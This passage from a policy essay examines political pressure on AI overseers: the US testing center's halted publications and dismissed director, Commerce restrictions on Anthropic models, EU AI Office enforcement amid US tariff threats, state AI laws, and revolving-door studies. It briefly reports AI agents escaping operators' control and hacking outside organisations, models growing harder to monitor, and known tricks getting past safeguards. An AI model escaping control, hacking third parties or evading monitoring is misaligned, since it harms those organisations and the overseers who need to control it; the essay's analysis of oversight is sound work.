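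The assessment rates GLM-5.2 as about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released half a year earlier, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The model would help users develop software exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models the center compared it with. It was possibly better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting attempts to hijack it or get past its safeguards with prompts. However, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, which lets them get around the safeguards.

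Later in July the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They found that it was well behind the leading American models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, and that it helped with attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

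The halt most likely covered only American models. The agencies did not finish the testing framework until around the start of August, so they were still carrying out the executive order when the center released both Chinese assessments. Officials might also have approved the two reports as individual exceptions. The Journal's sources described a halt to model assessments in general, so both explanations are inferred from what was published afterwards.

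The June order may have removed the option of reporting on American models more than it ended a regular series of reports. Since the center was renamed in 2025, the assessments of particular models in NIST's news listings have been of Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. An innocent explanation is that the center can download an open-weight model and write about it without asking anyone, whereas American companies lend it unreleased models under voluntary agreements and may want the results to stay private.

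These reports include American models mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. The findings on GLM-5.2 may all be accurate, but the center does not tell the public whether the newest American model helps with exploits.

The center has also continued to issue guidance. On 16 October the center, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. For instance, developers should restart an agent only after checking that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies also ask developers to report incidents and near misses to the center and the NSA, and to inform the public early where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Twelve days later the company Scale AI published DualChem, a 600-question chemistry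 test developed with the center. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The center still helps to design tests and asks developers for information, but in these cases it leaves developers or a contractor to inform the public.

### Dismissal

Burns had hardly started, so the White House cannot have removed him over a test result. His removal still showed his successors how quickly the job could end. The inequality in the previous section depends on the overseer's own estimate of the chance of punishment, whether or not anyone intends to punish. The two former officials who described the new reporting line asked for anonymity to protect staff who still work at the center, so at least some people who know it seem to put that chance well above zero.

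A director who may be gone in three months also has little reason to start a six-month study or to lose goodwill by defending an unpopular result. In Leaver's model of utility regulators, officials worry more about their reputation when they are close to their next job. An AI testing specialist's next employer may well be an AI company.

While the post is vacant, Raman might be harder to threaten than a full-time director, because his job does not depend on the center. But he is responsible for all of NIST, from atomic clocks to fire research, and the White House could retaliate against any part of it. He also has less time for the center than a full-time director would, and less reason to fight for it.

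Dismissal makes it harder to hold anyone to account, though it hides little from outsiders. Newspapers reported Burns's exit within days, but if a congressional committee asks Raman why the center went quiet in June, he can truthfully reply that he was not there yet.

The damage may be mostly limited to the center's leadership. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it continued its testing and research as before, and Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. A new director would inherit that team if its members stay.

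### Control of publication

Publication is one of the center's few ways to influence a developer. A company can ignore a private warning without losing customers, but if the warning is public, customers can ask about it, journalists can follow it up, and a legislator can quote it in a hearing. Once the results go only to officials, the center depends on those officials caring about them.

Keeping test results secret also affects who can complain about them. In Leaver's model, the bias towards leniency disappears if outsiders hear about none of a regulator's mistakes. Secrecy may not have that effect here, because a developer still sees its own result and can complain to the White House if it is harsh, while the public cannot complain about a lenient result it has never seen. Security officials could correct the imbalance by reading the results and objecting to lenient ones, and Cairncross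 seems to want strict testing, but outsiders cannot see whether officials do this.

National security is a good reason to keep the details of Mythos's cyberattacks secret, but a weaker reason to withhold a short summary of a model's risks. The center publicly warned that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, will help write exploits, so it evidently thought the warning would help defenders more than attackers. It would be odd if a similar warning were too dangerous to give about an American model whose developer controls access to it.

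Outsiders can get some of the missing information from AI companies' documentation and the British institute's findings. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one, according to Transformer. However, the companies choose what to include, and the British institute's access to new models is not guaranteed. News organisations reported in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In a letter that month, the British institute passed on Anthropic's statement that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini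 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any such arrangement was.

The pressure to silence the center came from within the government, and OpenAI's position makes it hard to describe the halt as a favour to the industry. The company publicly called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the center was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI also lobbied administration officials to preserve the center's power, according to the Journal's sources. The company may value good tests. It may also prefer a small civilian center, which cannot block anything, over security agencies, which analysts told the Journal might delay releases.

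### The reporting line

The center's staff formally answer to NIST and the Commerce Department, which also pay them, but they can hardly refuse if a White House office asks for changes to a draft. With two bosses, they have to guess which one matters more, and they may start to write drafts that won't prompt such requests, even if no one gives an improper instruction.

The arrangement is hard to challenge because it is informal. A written order would show who may direct the center and on what subjects, and Congress could question that person. The public does not currently know which office is involved, whether it sees results before they are final, or whether it treats all developers alike. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that officials should explain such decisions in public and were not doing so.

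Others think being close to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. They have a point, because a tester protects no one if nobody consults it, and the center had little say in the biggest decisions of the summer. In Britain, where the testing institute has more influence, Jade Leung is both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer. But Leung's two roles are public, and developers publish at least some of what her institute finds. The US center's annual allocation had not risen by November, and the bills that would raise it are up to Congress.

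Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. The halt, if the Journal's sources are right, is a form of muting. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, told a tester to change a score, or suppressed a particular result because of its content. The center's silence makes such evidence less likely to surface, so its absence is only mildly reassuring, but that doesn't justify assuming that someone interfered with the findings. A leaked draft that differed from the final version, or testimony from a staff member, would be much stronger evidence than anything available so far.

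### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

Political control of AI oversight has not always meant leniency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered restrictions on Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Straight Arrow News describes the order as a limit on foreign users, while NDTV says that the government blocked the models and that they later "returned to the market". Both descriptions could be accurate if Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones and had to withdraw the models from everyone. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks and said that the company had dealt with the government's concerns.

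This was a far heavier consequence for a developer than any the center could impose. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, half of it from two models, would lose about €577 million in sales if a government took both models off the market for three weeks, unless customers made up for it later. The EU's AI Office could fine the same company at most €600 million, and would first have to gather evidence and establish a breach.

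The center's tests do not seem to have decided the matter. Transformer attributes the order to a "war of influence" among people Trump listened to, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Politico's list of the officials who discussed the first response, which Transformer repeats, includes Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, the under secretary for industry and security, and three White House aides, but nobody from the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Later, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Ryan Baasch, a deputy director of the National Economic Council, argued for easier terms for the industry.

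The administration was feuding with Anthropic, but two facts suggest that the order was not retaliation. Mythos is capable of cyberattacks, so a government with no interest in the feud might also have wanted to restrict it. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, although it had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI. Retaliation might still have made the Anthropic order harsher or longer. Outsiders cannot tell, because they have not seen what the center found in its tests of the Anthropic models, or what Anthropic changed to satisfy Lutnick. If the center had published a short summary of the danger before the order and of the fix afterwards, they could judge whether three weeks was excessive, too short or about right.

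The episode also gives developers a reason to invest in knowing the president's advisers rather than in passing tests. If whether a model stays on the market depends on which advisers reach the president first, a small developer with a safe model but no contacts in Washington is at a disadvantage.

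## Trade threats, lawsuits and withheld funds: the European Union and the US states

The White House can remove the head of its own testing center. It cannot dismiss anyone at the AI Office in Brussels or in a state attorney general's office, but it can punish the governments they work for. A tariff on European cars hurts carmakers rather than the official who fined an American company. The carmakers complain to their national governments, which complain to the European Commission. The Commission negotiates the EU's trade deals and also enforces the AI Act, so its president oversees both the officials who want to avoid the tariff and those who could drop the case.

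The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff would add roughly €5 billion a year in duties if trade volumes held. That is far more than the maximum fine of €600 million for an AI company with a turnover of €20 billion.

### Two timelines

On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. The fine comprised €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for stopping app developers from steering users to cheaper offers outside Google's store, according to Geo News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026). TVN24's *Trump ostrzega UE. "Zapłaci bardzo wysoką cenę"* adds that Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties of up to 5% of its turnover.

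The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which lets the US government impose tariffs over foreign practices it considers unfair. He called the fine discriminatory and predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Mason, *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*). EU officials denied singling out American companies. Five of the seven companies the Commission has designated under the EU law are based in the United States, but that may only reflect which companies are the largest.

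He made his demand publicly and gave a reason, but it concerned a finding about a single company. Trade negotiators routinely ask for changes to foreign laws, and a president who objects to such a law can do the same, but asking for one penalty to be withdrawn is harder to defend.

Trump had made similar threats since February 2025, when he told his trade officials to consider tariffs against countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. Most of these threats concerned online platforms and digital taxes. But in April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, the voluntary document that explains how their makers can comply with the AI Act.

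The US government has also punished individuals. On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four European campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of pressing American platforms to censor American opinions. The main grievance was the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on harmful online content, which Breton had championed. He had also overseen the Commission's early work on the AI Act, but he left office in September 2024, so the ban could not affect his decisions as a commissioner.

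It could still affect people who have decisions to make. A serving commissioner might lose little more than some trips, but the threat would be serious for a young machine-learning specialist at the AI Office who hopes to work in California one day. It might also deter others from applying to the Office. No public evidence shows that the State Department has threatened anyone there.

| When | US pressure over EU digital rules | EU rules on AI |
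|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | | Drafting of the Code of Practice begins |
| February to April 2025 | Tariff threat over digital taxes and fines; letter against the draft Code | Third draft of the Code (March) |
| July to September 2025 | Trade deal caps most tariffs at 15%; new threats over digital rules and a Google fine | Code published (10 July); duties for general-purpose models apply, without fines (2 August) |
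| November 2025 | | Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| December 2025 | Threats against named European companies; visa bans | Omnibus under negotiation |
| July 2026 | Section 301 and tariff threat over the Google fine | Final preparations for enforcement |
| August 2026 | | Enforcement begins (2 August); first formal requests for information |
| November 2026 | | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic (6 November) |

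### How much the threats explain

Washington cannot have caused the lenient first year for makers of general-purpose models. Their duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until a year later. As 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, explains, the Act itself provides for this gap, and EU legislators adopted the Act in 2024, before Trump's second term. Until August 2026 the Office could only engage informally with companies, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

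For that year, the Commission promised to work closely with model makers, "in particular those who adhere to" the Code, as EUbusiness quotes it. This rewarded companies for signing. It may have been a sensible way to get them to follow a voluntary text, but it also gave the Commission a reason to keep signatories happy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company accepted only the safety and security chapter.

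It is harder to tell whether US pressure changed the Code itself. In early 2025, critics mainly complained that the draft treated risks to fundamental rights and democracy as less important than risks such as biological weapons. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) objected in March that the risks to rights and democracy were "the core of the systemic risks" that companies have to assess under the Act. The US mission's letter came a month later, so it cannot have prompted the draft's treatment of these risks. Companies had been lobbying throughout, and developers had close access to the drafters. Trump's February threat might have made the drafters more cautious, but the order of events doesn't show that it did.

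The Commission published the final Code in July 2025, about ten weeks late, despite the American objections. The Code identifies four main dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and mass manipulation. Threats to fundamental rights are not among these four, but the Commission still counts them among the systemic risks under the AI Act in its statement on the start of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

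The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and those for systems built into regulated products by a year. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. American and European companies both sell such software, and European banks, hospitals and manufacturers use it, so the delay is less clearly a concession to the United States than it first appears.

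The Commission did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic most directly. It probably would have done so if its main aim had been to placate Washington. The Omnibus package also gave Brussels more power over large American companies by putting the AI Office in charge of AI systems whose makers built the underlying model themselves. For these systems, the Office can inspect premises and interview people, according to Mondaq.

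In July 2025 more than 40 European executives, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules. The Commission's spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had impressed the Commission, also wanted those rules paused. The amendments also mean that machinery makers now have to follow only their own sector's safety rules, according to the European Parliament's summary.

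There were also practical reasons to postpone the rules. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show that a high-risk system is safe. National governments were late too. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025. Enforcing the rules on time would have meant holding companies to requirements that were not fully written, supervised by authorities that did not yet exist in many countries.

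However, late standards justify waiting until they are ready, not necessarily until a fixed date in December 2027. Companies also helped write the standards, and an industry that wanted a delay had little reason to finish them quickly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* relays a warning from some opponents of the package that weakening the Act's common rules would be "better for foreign companies than for European ones".

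Trade threats probably explain little of the Omnibus. At most, they made the Commission more receptive to what European companies already wanted. A commissioner who has to save a trade deal may be more willing to grant a carmaker's request if the US president wants the same thing, and the timing of events cannot rule that out.

Individual cases offer a better test, because an enforcer can drop or delay one without telling anybody. At the start of September 2025, Reuters reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had held up a fine against Google for abusing its position in online advertising because he was worried about American tariffs. The Commission announced the fine, €2.95 billion, a few days later. The tariff threat therefore affected this case, but it seems to have delayed the decision by less than a week. The Commission later fined Musk's platform X in December and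 Google again in July.

The AI Office also started enforcement on schedule, nine days after Trump threatened tariffs over the second Google fine, and it sent its first requests for information within the month. Officials may have chosen these requests because they would annoy Washington less than a formal investigation. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told reporters that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. But a new enforcer with few staff would probably have started with information requests anyway.

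### What the AI Office has done

The Office sent two sets of requests in August. The first, about how companies respected copyright, went to more than 30 that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. In the second, the Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' advice, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

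News reports often merge the two. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) connects the requests to more than 30 companies with the summer's hacking incidents, but most of those letters were about training data. Reports also disagree on the date. Mätzler gives 24 August and Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had reported the requests by 26 August. Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of Saturday 29 August, so Mondaq's date is probably the date of her post.

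It is less clear who received the security questions. Virkkunen first said that the Office had not written to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some. In November she told journalists that the request had gone to all the main AI companies and that all had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Office may have written to the others in the meantime. If it did not, it sent some companies a binding letter and only talked with others, and outsiders cannot check whether the difference was justified.

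In October, reports said the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, says the Office had found the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were separate from the August letters, because the topics Virkkunen listed in October match those of the letters, and in November she mentioned only the letters and the new questions of 6 November.

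In those new, more pointed questions, the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She suspected that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

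The letters went out three days after the US midterm elections, in which Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported that the EU hoped a weakened Trump would make a global agreement on AI more likely. But the Office had been asking questions since August, and the November letters followed from replies it had just read, so the timing does not show that Brussels waited for the vote before getting tougher.

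As of early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine or corrective order against the maker of a general-purpose model. That is weak evidence of pressure, because a fine within four months of the Office gaining the power to impose one would have been very unusual. The Commission took about two years from the start of its investigation to fine X, and 28 months to fine Google in July. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in July also happened before the Office could fine anyone.

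If a company's answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself without waiting years. It can also fine a company for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers, Mondaq notes. An evaluation would be a better early sign of strictness than a fine because it depends mainly on the Office's willingness and staff.

### How many people enforce the rules

Published counts of the Office's safety staff range from about 35 to more than 40, and most of them describe the same unit. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, which a Commission official provided in late July 2026. The Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 safety staff, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači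 kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays Politico, counts 37. A few arrivals and departures would explain the differences between these three counts.

According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen had earlier told an MEP that the safety unit employed over 40 people. Either the unit had shrunk slightly by July or she counted people the official left out, such as staff on loan. The lowest figure, about 35, comes from SaferAI, a research group that wants active enforcement. It is an estimate of how many people work on enforcement, not a count of the unit.

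The safest figure for the unit's staff in summer 2026 is therefore 38. With the compliance team included, 72 people could plausibly work on cases against model makers. In late 2024 the MEP Axel Voss argued that these two units alone needed at least 200 people.

McNeil (2026) writes in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office who would begin monitoring AI companies. But according to Soares, the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 went to the two units, the total would be 110.

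The EU AI Office's staff shortage has little to do with American pressure. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes it to salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, hiring that takes months, rules that limit jobs to EU citizens, and an informal wish to balance nationalities. Some applicants took other jobs while they waited. Tportal reports that the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, which includes the whole time the Code was being drafted. An official who wanted weak enforcement could get it by leaving these problems unsolved, but the Commission has similar problems in offices that no foreign government cares about.

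### Pressure to enforce fully

The Commission is also under pressure to be stricter. Shortly before 2 August, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", Soares reports. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said they wanted this on the record before the first decisions, because the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She thinks the Commission should focus on the few companies with the most capable models and examine biological risks before an accident happens.

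Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI hack from a company's blog post, according to 高. In May, MEPs had already called for urgent action over Anthropic's Mythos. Commission officials replied that existing laws were adequate if properly applied, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

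In the autumn, three campaign groups, two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. Uuk reports that they asked the Commission to be ready to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU itself to check companies' claims, such as how much computing power they use, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about their own models.

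These campaigners argued in public, addressed the rules for all advanced models and did not ask for a particular finding. They can embarrass the Commission but cannot threaten it with anything like a tariff. The greater risk is that they will lead the Office to chase whatever is in the news. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, who also wants the Act enforced, warned in Dagens PS against spending every resource on hacking and loss of control while neglecting other harms. The Office has 72 people, too few to satisfy both her and Touzet.

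### The order against state AI laws

In the United States, the federal government has put pressure on states that regulate AI, both on the legislators who write the laws and on the officials who apply them. Journalists can see when a legislator gives in by comparing versions of the law, but it is harder to see when an attorney general gives in, because the law stays the same and the cases are never brought.

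Trump's order of 11 December 2025 gave the US attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it. The order suggests arguing that a state law unlawfully regulates commerce between states or conflicts with federal rules. The commerce argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states.

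The administration argues that a company should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. This is a respectable argument for a federal law, which would probably benefit small developers most. But the order acts against state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement. It also calls for officials to draft a federal proposal that would leave some state rules in place, including those on child safety.

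The order also ties federal broadband money to state AI laws. Many states expected to have money left over, about $20 billion in total, after paying for construction under a $42 billion federal broadband programme. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to list the state AI laws it considered "onerous" and to make states with such laws ineligible for the leftover funds, as far as federal law allows. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar link from a budget bill.

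For other grants, federal agencies may require a state that already has a conflicting AI law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while it receives the money. This condition targets enforcers, so the state's legislators would not have to repeal anything or explain a vote. The law would remain in force, but companies would know that nobody would apply it to them.

The Justice Department first tested the lawsuits in Colorado. In April 2026 it joined a case that xAI, Musk's AI company, had brought against the state's law on discrimination by AI systems, which Trump's order had singled out for criticism. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in August 2025, months before the order, because companies and the governor, Jared Polis, thought it unworkable. The legislators were still trying to rewrite it when the department joined the case.

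A lawsuit is a fairer form of pressure than most, because the government has to give its reasons in public, the state can answer them, and a judge decides. But defending a lawsuit is expensive, and a state with a small legal department may prefer to weaken a good law instead.

By the spring of 2026, no state was publicly known to have lost broadband money over an AI law, but the threat could still be effective. A governor who saw a one-in-five chance of losing $300 million would face an expected loss of $60 million, far more than the state would collect in fines from AI companies in a typical year. Rural voters waiting for an internet connection would also blame the governor if the money were withheld.

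### New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models. One of its two sponsors was Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former software engineer who then ran for Congress. In November 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future named him its first target. Donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had committed more than $100 million to it. The fund argued that state laws like his would slow American companies and help China.

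Bores had already voted on the bill, but the campaign could still influence Governor Kathy Hochul, who had not yet signed it and faced an election of her own, and legislators in other states who were considering similar bills. One advertisement attacked Bores over his past work at the data company Palantir and the company's contracts with the immigration authorities. That is a good way to win votes in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, and it suggests that the fund did not expect voters there to dislike AI regulation.

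Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI rules, including Bores. Each company backed its own view of what the law should be, and voters decided the primary on 23 June 2026. The result of one crowded race would not prove much about the effect of the money, since endorsements, fame and local issues also affect who wins. The opposing fund had already warned other legislators the day it named its target. A member of a small state's assembly who cannot raise a million dollars may decide that an AI bill is not worth the risk.

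Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order, despite the threat of a lawsuit. She signed on the condition that the legislature would later pass amendments she had negotiated, as is common in New York. Technology companies had lobbied her to weaken the bill. She said the changes would give New York a common standard with California, which had passed its own law in September.

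The amendments removed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of serious harm. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first breach, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But they created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Companies must still report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

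The new office could offset some of the reduction in fines by catching more breaches. If the attorney general had caught one breach in twenty under the original text, the expected fine for a first breach would have been $500,000. With a maximum of $1 million, the state would have to catch one in two to match that. An office with skilled staff might do so for missed reports, which are fairly easy to spot, but probably not for cases where a developer misjudges how dangerous its model is. The office will depend on the governor and legislature for its budget, so companies that lobbied over the text have a reason to keep lobbying after the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

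## Careers, growth targets and access: how leniency is rewarded

Rewards for leniency leave fewer traces than threats, because an overseer who gains from being lenient has no reason to complain, while a government that faces a tariff or a lawsuit usually complains in public. A tester may hope for a job at the company whose model she is testing, and the chair of a regulator may keep his post by pleasing ministers who want economic growth. Officials who are writing a standard may get help from companies that expect a say in the text. All of these would count towards r, the reward for leniency in the earlier inequality. But some employers may prefer to hire a strict official, in which case the prospect of a job rewards strictness instead.

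### Future employers

The *revolving door* is the movement of staff between an overseer and the companies it oversees. An official who wants a job at one of these companies can impress it by doing it favours, which economists call rent seeking. She can also be strict and thorough, to show that she knows the rules better than the company's own staff. Economists call this the human capital hypothesis.

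The best evidence of favours comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over a million patent applications to the examiner who decided each one, the law firm that filed it and any firm that later hired the examiner to work on patents. The office assigns applications within a technical field more or less at random, so examiners cannot choose easy applications from a firm they like.

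Examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure comes from the strictest analysis, which compares the same examiner's decisions across firms and adjusts for some firms filing better applications. At that rate, an examiner who approved 67 of every 100 applications from other firms would approve about 75 or 76 from a future employer.

Several findings make it less likely that admiration for a firm's work led examiners both to approve its applications and to join it. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postal area as the one that hired them, where they may well have looked for jobs too. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Only examiners who later left the office favoured firms near their old university. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received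 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) found something close to the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers judged effort by the damages, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally, because 93% of the cases settled and wins and losses were therefore a poor measure.

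SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had obtained higher damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but were otherwise about as tough. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher on damages, criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive. Compared with lawyers who joined firms in the middle of the ranking for such work, those who joined firms at the 75th percentile had obtained 28% higher damages, and their cases were about 7% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and about 7% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. There were also some signs of favours, as lawyers who later joined these specialist firms were more lenient on certain measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

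The SEC study covers only cases that the agency decided to bring. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached that stage. The SEC does not release data on people it investigated but never charged, a gap that deHaan and colleagues acknowledge. A few years later, *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still described the research on SEC staff as inconclusive.

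*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector in periods of severe enforcement, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. The researchers think that banks pay for knowledge of the rules, so regulators may benefit from making rules complicated. A simpler explanation is that banks in trouble with their regulator need people who can get them out of it. The researchers call their test naive to some extent, because total numbers cannot show whether a particular supervisor spared a particular bank.

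These findings are compatible, because a lawyer can be tough on average and still be gentle with one firm. Only the patent data show directly how the same official treated different potential employers. The work also differs. A patent examiner's leniency draws little attention, because an applicant who receives a patent does not object. An SEC lawyer argues against experienced defence lawyers, who can see how good she is and may want to hire her. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly concludes that the revolving door's effects vary from agency to agency.

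An AI tester who writes confidential reports is probably more like the patent examiner. If she overlooks a dangerous ability, the developer will not complain and nobody else will know. A tester who publishes can build a reputation by finding what the developer missed, and developers have good reason to hire people with that skill. If the comparison holds, the US center may also have made its revolving door more harmful when it reportedly stopped publishing assessments. No one has yet tested the comparison on AI overseers, who are too few and too new for such a study.

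### Moves between laboratories and testing bodies

People have moved in both directions between AI companies and government AI institutes. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic that year. In Britain, Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the testing institute's chief scientist, and Jade Leung joined it from OpenAI. Collin Burns went from Anthropic to the US center and lost the job within days.

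None of these moves shows that anyone did a company a favour. Under Kelly, the American institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model in November 2024, which found that known tricks got past most of the safeguards the Americans tested. Someone hoping for a job at Anthropic would be unlikely to want to publish that, unless she expected the company to value candour. A favour done in a confidential exchange, however, would be much harder to detect.

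Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) disagreed about how much the revolving door matters in AI. Some did not see it as a major problem yet. Others expected it to grow once there were binding rules, because companies would pay for help interpreting the rules, and the people who had written them would have valuable contacts. One expert compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible specialists were independent of the industry.

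This shortage is also the main argument for hiring from laboratories. A tester who has trained large models knows where they tend to fail and which of a developer's excuses are plausible. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that such people could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants the center to recruit them for "tours of duty". That would probably bring in better people, but most of them would be thinking about their next employer from the day they arrive.

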